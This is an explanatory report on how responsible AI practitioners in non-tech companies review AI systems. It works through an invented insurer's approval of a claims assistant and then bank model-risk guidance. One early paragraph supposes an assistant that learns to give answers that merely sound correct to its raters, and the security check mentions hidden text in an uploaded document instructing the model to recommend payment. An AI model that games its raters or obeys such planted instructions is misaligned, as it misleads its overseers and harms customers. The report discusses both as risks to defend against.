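# What responsible AI practitioners inside ordinary companies actually do

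## Who these practitioners are and how they have been studied

Responsible AI (RAI) is the work of keeping an organisation's AI fair, safe, explainable, accountable and respectful of privacy. Technology companies began to take it seriously around 2018. Banks, insurers, hospitals, retailers and manufacturers now also employ people to do this work because they have become heavy users of AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 33% of American companies with 250 or more employees used AI in January 2026, and 42% by August.

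One such employer is a multinational with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes RAI work there from June 2024 to May 2025. Five of the paper's nine authors work for the luxury group LVMH and the other four are at Stanford University. When the work began, the multinational had an RAI Charter, a statement of principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy that formally applied to every unit, but it did not yet have a central way to check whether units followed it. Each unit ran its own data infrastructure and decided which AI systems to develop and use, and a central RAI Office was still being set up.

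To find out what the units were doing, staff at the group first examined algorithms that were in frequent use or carried high risks. These systems recommended products, forecast sales or picked the audience for a campaign. For each one, the team sent questions to the people involved, covering nine areas, including reliability, privacy and accountability. At first they followed up with long interviews. Halfway through, they switched to written answers and used interviews only to clear up specific points, which let more people in more places take part. They spoke to lawyers and AI governance staff at group level, and to data scientists, product owners and project leads in the units. They checked what people told them against internal documents and used a standard template for model cards, which describe a model, its tests and its limits. They found that units interpreted the same principle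 differently and that responsibility for overseeing risk was inconsistent.

Most of this work is asking questions, reading and writing things down, and very little of it is programming. The case is unusual in one respect, since few companies can call on Stanford researchers to help with the assessment. The team also looked only at AI that the group had developed itself, not at products from outside suppliers. A company that buys most of its AI would have a different job, because the people who trained the models would not be colleagues it could send questions to.

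### Practitioners, providers and deployers

An RAI practitioner is someone whose job formally includes RAI work, whether their title is AI governance lead, model validator, AI ethics specialist or something else. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) lists the duties of several practitioners at an e-commerce platform, which is more like a technology firm than a shop. A senior RAI program manager there is responsible for the protocols for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail to find its weaknesses, and reports to leadership on its progress. A compliance lead handles safety tests before release and tracks the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. A risk and compliance lead checks systems against the company's RAI policy and grades the severity of reported failures.

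In this report, an ordinary company is a firm whose main business is neither AI nor software. It is usually a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. A provider builds the model or product and supplies it to others. AI governance means the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation decides which AI to use and how.

Saeri and colleagues illustrate why the difference between provider and deployer matters with a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned stock. The hospital risks less accurate diagnoses for patients with darker skin, while the retailer risks losing money to fraudsters who exploit weaknesses in the image detection. Both control how they deploy the model but had no control over its training, so their responsibility differs from the provider's. An RAI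 practitioner at the hospital might compare the model's error rates across the hospital's own patients and agree with clinicians on who rechecks negative results.

Alignment research, by contrast, is technical research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Suppose the hospital's tool were an assistant that explains diagnoses in words, and the provider had trained it by rewarding answers that doctors rated highly. The assistant may have learned to give correct answers or just answers that sound correct to doctors, and the two can look much the same during training. Alignment researchers try to find out which it learned and to devise a training method that reliably produces correct answers. Deciding whether the hospital should use the assistant, for which patients and under whose supervision, is RAI work. The hospital's practitioner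 would like to know what the assistant learned but has no access to the training process that might reveal it.

### Seven kinds of job

The two fields overlap in job advertisements. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. The largest group of vacancies was for technical researchers, whose subjects included alignment as well as fairness and privacy. Rismani and Moon used the postings and interviews to build an ontology, a structured list of roles with the duties and skills for each.

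| Role | Main duties | Postings | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | Research on fairness, explainability, safety, alignment and privacy, in support of the company's needs | 24 | 2 |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | Impact assessments; liaison between research, product, policy and legal teams | 14 | 3 |
| Data scientist | Develops models and tests them for fairness and transparency; interprets regulations and standards | 10 | 0 |
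| Engineer | Builds tools and workflows for testing bias, explainability and safety | 8 | 0 |
| Manager | Brings RAI into product development, or launches a programme across the organisation | 7 | 5 |
| Policy analyst | Interprets a policy, puts it into effect internally and deals with regulators | 4 | 1 |
| Director | Sets the strategy for adopting principles company-wide and builds up internal capacity | 4 | 2 |

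A handful of jobs fitted none of these, among them data ethicist, dataset lead and AI ethics consultant.

The ontology does not divide its seven roles by type of employer, so we can only infer which ones an ordinary company would have. Such a company has little use for the technical researcher, since it does not develop the underlying technology. Rismani and Moon point to earlier work suggesting that often only large technology companies can afford RAI practitioners, while small and medium-sized firms rely on public material or hire consultants when they need them. The most likely roles are the manager and the policy analyst, with a director above them in a large group. People in these roles persuade colleagues, interpret rules and set up procedures, which roughly matches the work done during the year at the retail and hospitality group. A bank or insurer that builds its own credit or pricing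 models would probably also have the data scientist, perhaps under an older title such as model validator.

That older title reveals a weakness in the method. Rismani and Moon searched job sites for phrases like "AI ethics lead" and "Responsible AI lead", and added postings from mailing lists in the field. This search was unlikely to find a model validator or a hospital safety officer who had simply acquired AI duties. The postings were all in English, from companies in North America and Europe, and the latest appeared eight months before ChatGPT was released. The list of roles is still a useful vocabulary, but the counts are a poor guide to how common each job is now, especially outside technology firms.

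### What the studies can and cannot show

The fullest account of the evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, then ran keyword searches in four computer science databases, searched broader collections such as PubMed and Web of Science, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers that dealt with AI specifically and drew on interviews, surveys or similar work with people in industry. They excluded papers that only presented a tool and studies confined to the public sector.

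All nine reviewers have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five of them work in the technology industry, at Microsoft Research.

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops, often in combination with interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* is typical in its use of semi-structured interviews. The 25 software practitioners interviewed reported paying more attention to fairness, inclusiveness and reliability than to transparency and accountability.

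Such reports are good evidence of what practitioners care about, what gets in their way and how a procedure is supposed to run. They are much weaker evidence of whether the procedure works. If a practitioner says that every new system goes through a fairness check, the interviewer cannot tell whether colleagues skip it in a busy quarter or whether it has ever improved a system. A researcher who spent three months in the office could answer the first question, and an experiment that assigned the check to only some teams could partly answer the second. There is very little research of either kind.

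Participants are also volunteers, and people who give up an hour to talk about AI ethics probably care about it more than colleagues who ignore the invitation. Rismani and Moon, for example, found their interviewees through professional contacts, online searches and the author lists of two academic AI ethics conferences. Companies can also be hard to get answers from. When Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 large companies to ask whether the documents collected about them were correct and complete, 16 responded.

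Most of the people in the corpus live in Western countries, and only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. This probably affects the results. Deng and colleagues mention a 2023 comparison in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions.

The larger problem for understanding ordinary companies is that the participants in these studies mostly work at technology firms. The reviewers chose 2018 as the start of their search because most technology companies became active in RAI that year, and they found only a few studies focused on regulated fields such as finance, human resources and healthcare. Recruiting across industries does not by itself fix this. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) covered several industries and included non-technical staff from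 marketing operations and customer support, but the most common industry among its participants was still software as a service.

Researchers have also spoken mainly to machine learning engineers, RAI specialists and designers who study users. Deng and colleagues name compliance officers, lawyers, executives and procurement staff among the people who shape AI systems but whom the research has largely overlooked. This gap may matter more in a company that buys its AI than in a technology firm, because the purchase contract can determine what the company can later inspect. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which came out after the review's cut-off, does cover ordinary companies. Ten of its 20 interviewees work at five banks, and two more work at development banks. But all ten at the five banks are managers, developers or strategic leaders. The two interviewees with "internal regulator" in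 their job description work for an AI vendor and an electronic money issuer.

Most of the 161 studies concern predictive models, such as those that score loan applications or rank job candidates. Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI, which produces text, images or code and often reaches the deployer through a chain of other companies. Few of the studies would help an ordinary company that now spends its time reviewing chatbots see how others do that work.

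Part of the explanation is that companies protect their internal processes, so outsiders seldom get to watch AI governance happen inside a team. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, could do so because Jarvers was the AI Governance Officer of the company they studied. They condensed the parts of the EU AI Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements, held a workshop where the development team worked out how to meet them, surveyed the participants before and after, and tracked what became of three of the requirements. Interviews alone rarely allow that kind of follow-up. The drawback is that Jarvers was studying colleagues and a programme Jarvers was responsible for, which is why an outside researcher helped to run the workshop. The company was also an AI start-up, with about ten people in development and related roles, so even this study shows governance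 inside a technology firm.

Researchers can also study public documents, which don't require access to a company's staff and do cover ordinary companies. Saeri and colleagues examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies had published and estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 did not publicly acknowledge a single AI risk. They caution that a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing, so the figure measures disclosure and is at best a rough guide to the work inside companies.

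### From improvised advocacy to formal roles

Despite these limits, the review finds a clear change over time. Before 2023, researchers mostly met individual advocates who had taken up RAI on their own initiative. Developers discovered bias by chance or raised it in what one study called "water cooler conversations", and organisations often acted only after a public incident. From 2023 onwards, researchers increasingly met engineers, data scientists, policy analysts and AI ethics specialists who had RAI in their job descriptions. They also found more written procedures and steering committees, and some practitioners whose performance targets included good documentation. But resources have not kept up with these formal roles. Practitioners complained about weak organisational support throughout the period, and many lack the technical knowledge they need to use their tools. Deng and colleagues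 also suspect that some of the new procedure is symbolic compliance, which satisfies a rule on paper without changing the underlying practice.

It is harder to say how far the change has reached ordinary companies. The review cites three studies on finance, human resources and healthcare, in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expert staff to carry it out. These studies date from 2020 to 2022, so they describe the earlier period and cannot show whether these sectors have since caught up.

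The evidence for the trend also comes largely from comparing interviews from different years, with different people and companies each time. Once companies create RAI posts, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, so RAI will look more formal in the interviews even if little has changed for developers elsewhere in the company.

Interviewing the same people again avoids this problem. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues report that 26 practitioners took part in both years and that these practitioners, regardless of their own RAI experience, saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. This is the best evidence of change over time in the review, because a different mix of interviewees cannot explain it, but it only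 shows what people perceived. Vaast studied how developers handle decisions with reasonable arguments on opposing sides, and the interviewees were people who build AI systems. Their observations are better evidence of the mood in development teams than of the daily work of people whose job is to review what those teams produce.

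## How a proposed AI use is reviewed, from request to monitoring

People who review what other teams build or buy usually do so through a use-case review, a company's internal procedure for approving, changing or refusing a proposed use of AI. Studies of these reviews each cover a single step, often at technology firms or public agencies.

The following example, including all its numbers, is invented to show how the steps connect. A mid-sized insurer sells home and motor policies, and its 90 claims handlers process about 40,000 claims a year. The claims department wants to buy an assistant that reads a claim file, summarises it, recommends whether to pay, query or decline the claim, and drafts the letter to the customer. The vendor is a small software company whose product runs on a large language model from a third company, the model developer.

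| Step | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A form describing the proposed use | Claims manager | A description that others can check |
| Inventory | The completed form | RAI lead | An entry with an owner and a review date |
| Risk sorting | The description and a scoring rule | RAI lead | A rating that sets the depth of the review |
| Vendor questions | A questionnaire and the vendor's documents | Procurement and RAI lead | Written answers and a list of gaps |
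| Legal, privacy and security checks | The answers, the contract and a map of where data goes | Lawyer, privacy officer, security engineer | Objections and required changes |
| Conditions | All findings so far | RAI lead and claims manager | Limits on the use |
| Sign-off | A short summary with the remaining risks | Chief operating officer | Approval, refusal or a trial |
| Monitoring and incidents | Samples, complaints, notices from the vendor | Claims manager and RAI lead | Corrections, a pause or withdrawal |

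### From request to risk rating

The claims manager fills in the request form as follows.

| Question (invented form) | Claims manager's answer |
|---|---|
| What will the system do, and what will people still do? | It summarises, recommends and drafts. A handler decides. |
| Whom will it affect? | 90 handlers and everyone who makes a claim |
| What data will it receive? | Claim forms, photos, repair quotes, sometimes medical details |
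| What happens when it is wrong? | The handler corrects it. |
| How well do you do this work now? | About 45 minutes a file. We have no error rate. |

The RAI lead sends the form back because of the last two answers. Handlers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and they may stop looking once the recommendations are usually right. Without a current error rate, nobody could tell later whether the assistant had made decisions better or worse. To estimate that rate, two senior handlers re-examine 300 closed claims and disagree with the original decision in 18 (6%).

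The wording of the request matters a lot because everyone after the claims manager works from it. If the manager had copied the vendor's phrase "document summarisation", the reviewers would have had little reason to ask about declined claims. A form with questions specific to claims would help, but such tailoring is uncommon. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly use RAI guidelines and toolkits, but that these seldom fit particular applications, industries or stages of work. Their evidence comes mostly from technology firms.

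The RAI lead then adds the assistant to the inventory, the insurer's list of its AI systems. Each entry gives the system's owner, purpose, supplier, underlying model, data, risk rating and next review date. If a developer announces a fault in a model, the insurer can use the list to find every system that runs on that model. Inventories go out of date easily. Staff need approval for a new system, so they have a reason to register it, but they have little reason to report that they now use an old one differently.

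The insurer decides how closely to examine a system by scoring the likelihood and severity of harm from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. A total of 12 or more means a full review. The claims manager suggests 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which makes 6. The RAI lead raises severity to 4 because a wrongly declined claim could leave a family unable to repair a flooded house. This brings the total to 12 and moves the assistant from a short review to a full one. To limit the effect of such disagreements, the insurer also requires a full review of any system that influences whether a customer gets money, whatever its score.

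The choice of scoring rule can matter just as much. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) compares the verdicts that different rules give on the same synthetic cases. One case had a risk score of 25. A method from Amazon Web Services, as implemented, gave it a conditional go, the same verdict as for cases with a risk score of 4. The rule in that method's own documentation rejected it. The paper's new framework allowed it only in shadow mode, which usually means the system runs alongside staff and nobody acts on its output. Because the cases are synthetic, the comparison cannot show which verdict is right. It does show that a company can document a rule that rejects a risky use but implement a version that allows it.

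### What a buyer can find out

Because the insurer bought the assistant, the RAI lead has to ask the vendor for the training data and test results, and the vendor may have to ask the model developer. If the insurer had built the assistant, the lead could have asked colleagues. In a bank that built its own, a separate team of model validators would probably check the data and results too.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little about anyone further away. This makes risks difficult to assess, because doing so requires knowing both how the developer produced the system and how the customer will use it. In the example, the model developer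 knows how it trained its model but not that the model now recommends declining flood claims. The insurer knows its policies and customers but cannot inspect or influence the training. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody in the chain knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably. They say risk management is arguably the wrong approach for these chains, even though the EU AI Act relies on it.

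Their argument is legal and conceptual, without interviews or measurements, but later work on language models describes a mechanism for it. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before the user's input. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in a chain can add its own system prompt and can see only its own. Suppose the vendor tells the model to keep summaries short and the insurer tells it to mention every relevant policy exclusion. The summaries might list the exclusions and drop the customer's explanation, and neither company could work out why from its own instructions.

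The insurer can at least ask. Its questionnaire includes the following questions.

| Question to the vendor (invented) | Vendor's answer | What the RAI lead does next |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the product run on, and will you warn us before it changes? | A leading model, which we update continuously | Asks for 30 days' notice in the contract |
| Which claims did you use to build and test it? | Diverse, anonymised insurance data | Asks for countries, years and types of policy |
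| How often is the recommendation wrong, and how did you measure that? | 94% accuracy in internal tests | Plans a test on the insurer's own claims |
| Do error rates differ between groups of customers? | We have not measured this | Adds the comparison to that test |
| Who can read our files, how long do they keep them, and does anyone train on them? | We delete after 30 days; the model developer's terms also apply | Gets the developer's terms |
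| Can we switch off recommendations and keep the summaries? | Yes, in the administrator settings | Tries the switch before launch |

Real vendors give answers much like these, at least to governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, wrote a factsheet of 23 open questions for companies that want to sell them AI. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied this factsheet in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers also scored 39 completed factsheets from 1 (little or nothing disclosed) to 3.

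Vendors did best at describing their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". They did little better on performance. 21 factsheets contained no results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others reported a figure such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test data, so a buyer could not interpret it.

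The vendors' reasons only partly apply to a private buyer. Some feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests, and many treated the factsheet as an advertisement because the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable registry. An insurer can sign a confidentiality agreement and may learn more as a result. But vendors also told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not get information about the training data of models they had licensed from other companies. A confidentiality agreement with the vendor would not provide that information, and a mid-sized insurer has little leverage over a model developer with which it has no contract.

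*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives two further reasons why the company using the AI may not learn of a risk, even if every supplier is honest. A supplier may not know that it has created the risk, or the risk may come from how several companies' components interact and appear only once the system is in use. A questionnaire would not reveal either kind of risk, so the buyer needs to try the product on its own material.

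The RAI lead therefore has the assistant process the 300 claims that the senior handlers re-examined. It recommends the wrong decision in 27 of them, or 9%, compared with 6% for the original handlers. Fifteen of the errors are in the 60 water damage claims. On the other 240 claims it makes 12 errors, or 5%, which is close to the handlers' overall rate. The vendor's 94% accuracy figure may well have been true of its own test claims, but it did not show how well the assistant would apply this insurer's policies on burst pipes.

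### Legal, privacy and security checks, and who is missing from them

The lawyer starts with the contract. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI providers usually offer smaller customers standard terms, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim responsibility for the results of its use. Data protection law fits this relationship badly because it probably treats the customer as the controller, the party mainly responsible for personal data, and the provider as a processor that follows instructions, even though the provider decides how the technology works. The insurer's lawyer gets the vendor to promise 30 days' notice of model changes, but the vendor does not agree to pay for wrong recommendations.

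Meanwhile, the privacy officer notices that some files contain medical details the assistant does not need for property claims. The security engineer asks what happens if a customer uploads a repair quote with hidden text instructing the model to recommend payment. The insurer changes how it prepares files to address both concerns.

Every specialist can be satisfied at this step without anyone having asked how the assistant will treat policyholders, who do not take part in the review. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) provides some evidence about who is consulted. It draws on 56 guidance documents from 29 non-commercial organisations, a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems and interviews with ten of them. The guidance mostly recommends participation as a way to give affected communities more influence over AI. In practice, 58%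 of the survey participants had involved typical end users, but only 11% had involved people who are affected without using the system, even though 32% expected their system to affect such people. Expecting an effect made no statistically significant difference to whether teams involved them.

One difference remained statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons. Teams building for regulated industries involved legal or compliance staff in 59% of cases, compared with 29% elsewhere. If that pattern holds for insurance, the example is realistic both in its heavy legal review and in not mentioning customers.

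The sample covers several industries, but the largest share of the systems, 37%, were for the technology industry. The interviewees included people in manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, logistics and transport, though five of the ten listed technology among their industries. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the survey participants through Prolific, a paid online panel, where they had to rely on screening questions because they could not filter for AI practitioners directly. They also asked about developing AI, whereas a buyer enters later, when the vendor has already decided what the product is for, and has less room to act on what affected people say.

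The insurer's RAI lead reads the next best source, a year of complaints about declined claims. Many come from customers with limited English, who had written very short accounts of what happened. The RAI lead goes back to the test results and finds that the assistant recommended querying short accounts far more often than long ones.

### Conditions and sign-off

The RAI lead and the claims manager agree on the following conditions (also invented):

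- The assistant handles claims under £5,000 and no water damage claims.
- Only a handler can decline or query a claim, and only after reading the customer's own account.
- In one claim in ten, the handler records a decision before seeing the recommendation.
- The insurer removes medical details before a file goes to the vendor.
- After any change of model, the RAI lead repeats the test on the 300 claims.
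- The approval lapses after six months unless the chief operating officer renews it.

Conditions like these tend to fail because they use up the time the system was supposed to save. A manager under pressure may reduce human review to a sample, and the sample may be too small. In a hypothetical design from *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, staff review 600 of 1,644 cases a day. The modelled loss is $827,820, more than the $300,000 the company was prepared to accept.

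The chief operating officer then signs. High-ranking signatories now seem to be common. In a KPMG survey of senior business leaders, reported in *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* (Kelly, 2026), 64% of UK firms placed accountability for AI decisions with top executives, compared with 54% of firms elsewhere in the world. The UK figure comprised 39% that named a particular executive and 25% that chose the chief executive or the executive committee. The respondents were describing their own rank, however, and a signature is weak evidence of how closely anyone read the file. It also doesn't show whether the RAI lead could have stopped the purchase against the signatory's wishes.

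Interviews in Switzerland give a less orderly picture. Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, interviewed 11 people between June and September 2024. Nine worked in RAI-related positions and two were academics who advise companies. The team then held a workshop with 13 participants, nine of them from six companies. They sorted the difficulties into five groups:

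- **Economic:** Companies often have no dedicated budget for RAI or underestimate the time it takes. This was the most frequent complaint.
- **Structural and procedural:** Responsibility is spread across legal, IT and digital responsibility teams, with little involvement from top management.
- **Conceptual and technical:** Staff are unsure what terms such as transparency mean in their daily work or how to measure them.
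- **Cultural and behavioural:** Companies wait to see what others do.
- **Regulatory:** Interviewees found the EU AI Act vague for their industry and did not know what Switzerland would require.

The economic problem directly affects sign-off. One interviewee said that checks could make some projects unviable and that, as a manager keen on such a project, "I might consider ways to circumvent such checks". The interviewee was speaking hypothetically, but the claims manager would be in much the same position if the conditions wiped out the savings.

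Viganò and colleagues also charted the five groups by how much a company can control each problem and how easily it can observe it. They judged unclear responsibilities the most controllable, since a company can assign roles itself, and regulation the least. The placements are their own interpretation. Only part of the evidence concerns ordinary companies, because most interviewees came from consultancies and other service providers, including two small ethics consultancies, a global consulting firm and a company that sells AI compliance. Advisers see many clients, but mostly ones that have asked for help.

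### Monitoring and incidents

After launch, the claims manager checks each month how often handlers agree with the assistant, how many claims they decline and what customers complain about. If agreement rises to 99%, the assistant may have become very good, or the handlers may have stopped checking its recommendations. Handlers decide one claim in ten without seeing the recommendation, which helps the manager tell which has happened. If they agree with the assistant much less often on those claims, the recommendations are probably swaying them on the rest.

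In the fourth month, the share of claims the assistant recommends declining rises from 8% to 13%. A handler notices that it has begun to treat late reporting as grounds for refusal, which the insurer's policies do not allow. The vendor says it has changed nothing, but two days later it discovers that the model developer released an update two weeks earlier. Cobbe and colleagues warn about this kind of delay, since odd behaviour may be a customer's first sign of a problem further up the supply chain, and the customer may then struggle to find out where it arose.

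The claims manager switches off the recommendations but keeps the summaries. The RAI lead pulls every claim that handlers have declined since the update, and senior handlers reopen 21 of them. The insurer writes to those customers, records the incident in the inventory and repeats the 300-claim test before turning the recommendations back on.

The insurer could stop quickly because someone had tried the switch before launch. Many organisations have made no such preparation. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and related work. It found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed it could do so within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. IDM's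 *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed. ISACA chose respondents by profession, so the results probably mix technology firms with ordinary companies. Not knowing is still a poor sign, because auditors and security staff are among the people a company would call in an emergency.

### Uses that never reach review

This process depends on someone filling in the form, and employees often start using AI without doing so. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) collects several surveys. In May 2026 the career platform Resume Now surveyed 1,020 employees and found that 76% used AI tools they had found themselves. The identity software company Okta reported that 52% of workers use tools their employer has not approved. In a survey for the software company PagerDuty, 43%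 of office professionals had entered work correspondence into public AI tools, and about a third had shared customer or financial data with them. In October, Hale's *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

The figures differ partly because the surveys used different questions. Tools that employees find themselves are not necessarily forbidden, and 41% of Resume Now's respondents had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employer. Okta sells products for controlling access to software, so it benefits from a high number. Still, none of these surveys suggests that the problem is rare. An inventory that contains only approved systems could miss much of what staff use.

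Many organisations also lack comprehensive written rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that 38% of respondents in the ISACA poll said their organisation had a comprehensive AI policy, 30% a limited one and 25% none. An RAI lead cannot count on executives to set the example either. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls.

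AI features inside existing software miss review for a different reason. Suppose the insurer's email supplier adds a button that summarises long messages, and handlers start using it on customers' complaints. The insurer has bought nothing new, so procurement has no reason to send a form. The handlers have broken no rule that they know of, and would probably not mention the button in a survey about unapproved tools. Inventories can include such features if someone thinks to look for them. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* examines real inventory records, including one from the US Environmental Protection Agency that covers AI assistants in the mapping software Esri.

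The insurer's IT administrators now turn new AI features off by default and forward suppliers' release notes to the RAI lead. Every quarter, the lead also asks each department which AI tools it uses. Okta's Harish Peri warns that outright bans tend to lead people to hide their AI use, so the insurer answers low-risk requests within two days. In the first round of questions, the lead learns that some handlers have been pasting customers' letters into a free chatbot to translate them. The lead finds them an approved translation tool the same week, because a ban alone would have left them unable to read the letters.

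## How banks and hospitals fold AI into older control functions

The insurer described above had an RAI lead to run its reviews. A large bank can review its AI closely without one, because it already employs model validators, whose job is to check models that other people built. Hospitals have committees of clinicians that decide which drugs and devices to adopt. When these people review AI, they apply the methods they know. Validators compare predictions with results, while clinicians ask who will respond to an alert and what that person should do.

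### Model validation in a bank

Banks call this work model risk management. For 15 years, the main US guidance on it was SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, after the financial crisis, by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to have models checked by people who had not built them (independent validation). These validators assessed whether a model's design made sense (conceptual soundness), compared its output with what later happened (outcomes analysis) and made sure that someone kept watching the model in use (ongoing monitoring).

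In a hypothetical case, a bank builds a model that estimates how likely borrowers are to default. The validator reads the developers' documents and asks why they left out loans made during the pandemic. The validator then checks a group of older loans for which the model predicted a 2% default rate and finds that 3.1% of the borrowers defaulted. The developers may have to recalibrate the model, or the bank may use it only for the kinds of loan where it works. After launch, the bank regularly checks whether new applicants still resemble the people in the original data.

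The lending department asks for the model and uses it, but does not judge whether it is good enough. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the developers as the first line of defence, because they test the model before anyone else does. Validators are the second line. They review the developers' results, run their own tests, and check that the installed model behaves like the one they tested. Internal auditors then check the validators' work, without recalculating figures such as the default rate. An auditor might pick 20 models from the bank's inventory and see whether each has a validation report and whether anyone acted on its findings.

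Supervisors call the attitude they want from validators "effective challenge". It requires enough expertise to find the flaws in a model, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the organisation that departments such as lending can't ignore them.

### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). Validators still examine conceptual soundness, outcomes and ongoing performance, but banks have more freedom in how they organise this work. The agencies now give more weight to a validation's rigour than to the validators' place in the organisation. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits that use or monitors it more closely.

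The guidance is also limited in scope and force. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this definition as an attempt to reduce the number of systems that banks must put through the process. The agencies also promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

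The most important change for AI is a footnote in which the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing output, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models are still covered, so the guidance applies to a machine-learning model that predicts defaults but not to an assistant that summarises the loan application. The agencies leave the bank to choose suitable controls for the assistant through its own risk management. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

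Supervisors still asked about these systems in the meantime. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that supervisors had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. A validator at a state bank can therefore expect questions about a chatbot even though the federal guidance on models does not apply to it.

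The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses the term for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, whereas in alignment research it means AI far more capable than people. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which are roughly what the April guidance left out.

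The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A faulty lending assistant creates credit and compliance risks, which the bank should manage as it does its other credit and compliance risks. This approach favours making existing control staff responsible for AI over building a separate AI department, but it changes how they rank systems. Validators are used to treating complexity as a source of risk, and the April guidance also counts it, along with a model's purpose and how much business depends on it. For generative and agentic systems, the OCC suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure, how much the system is allowed to do and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal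 documents.

The OCC's framework sets no new requirements for banks, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC says only that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and that banks may adapt how often they validate and how independent the validators are. The framework therefore indicates what examiners may ask about without specifying what would satisfy them.

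### Why validation is harder with language models

The model that predicts defaults gives the same applicant the same score each time, and within a few years the bank learns who defaulted. A language model that summarises customer complaint calls, one of the uses Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe, may write two different summaries of the same call. No later event shows which was right, so someone has to read the transcript and judge, and two readers may disagree about what was important.

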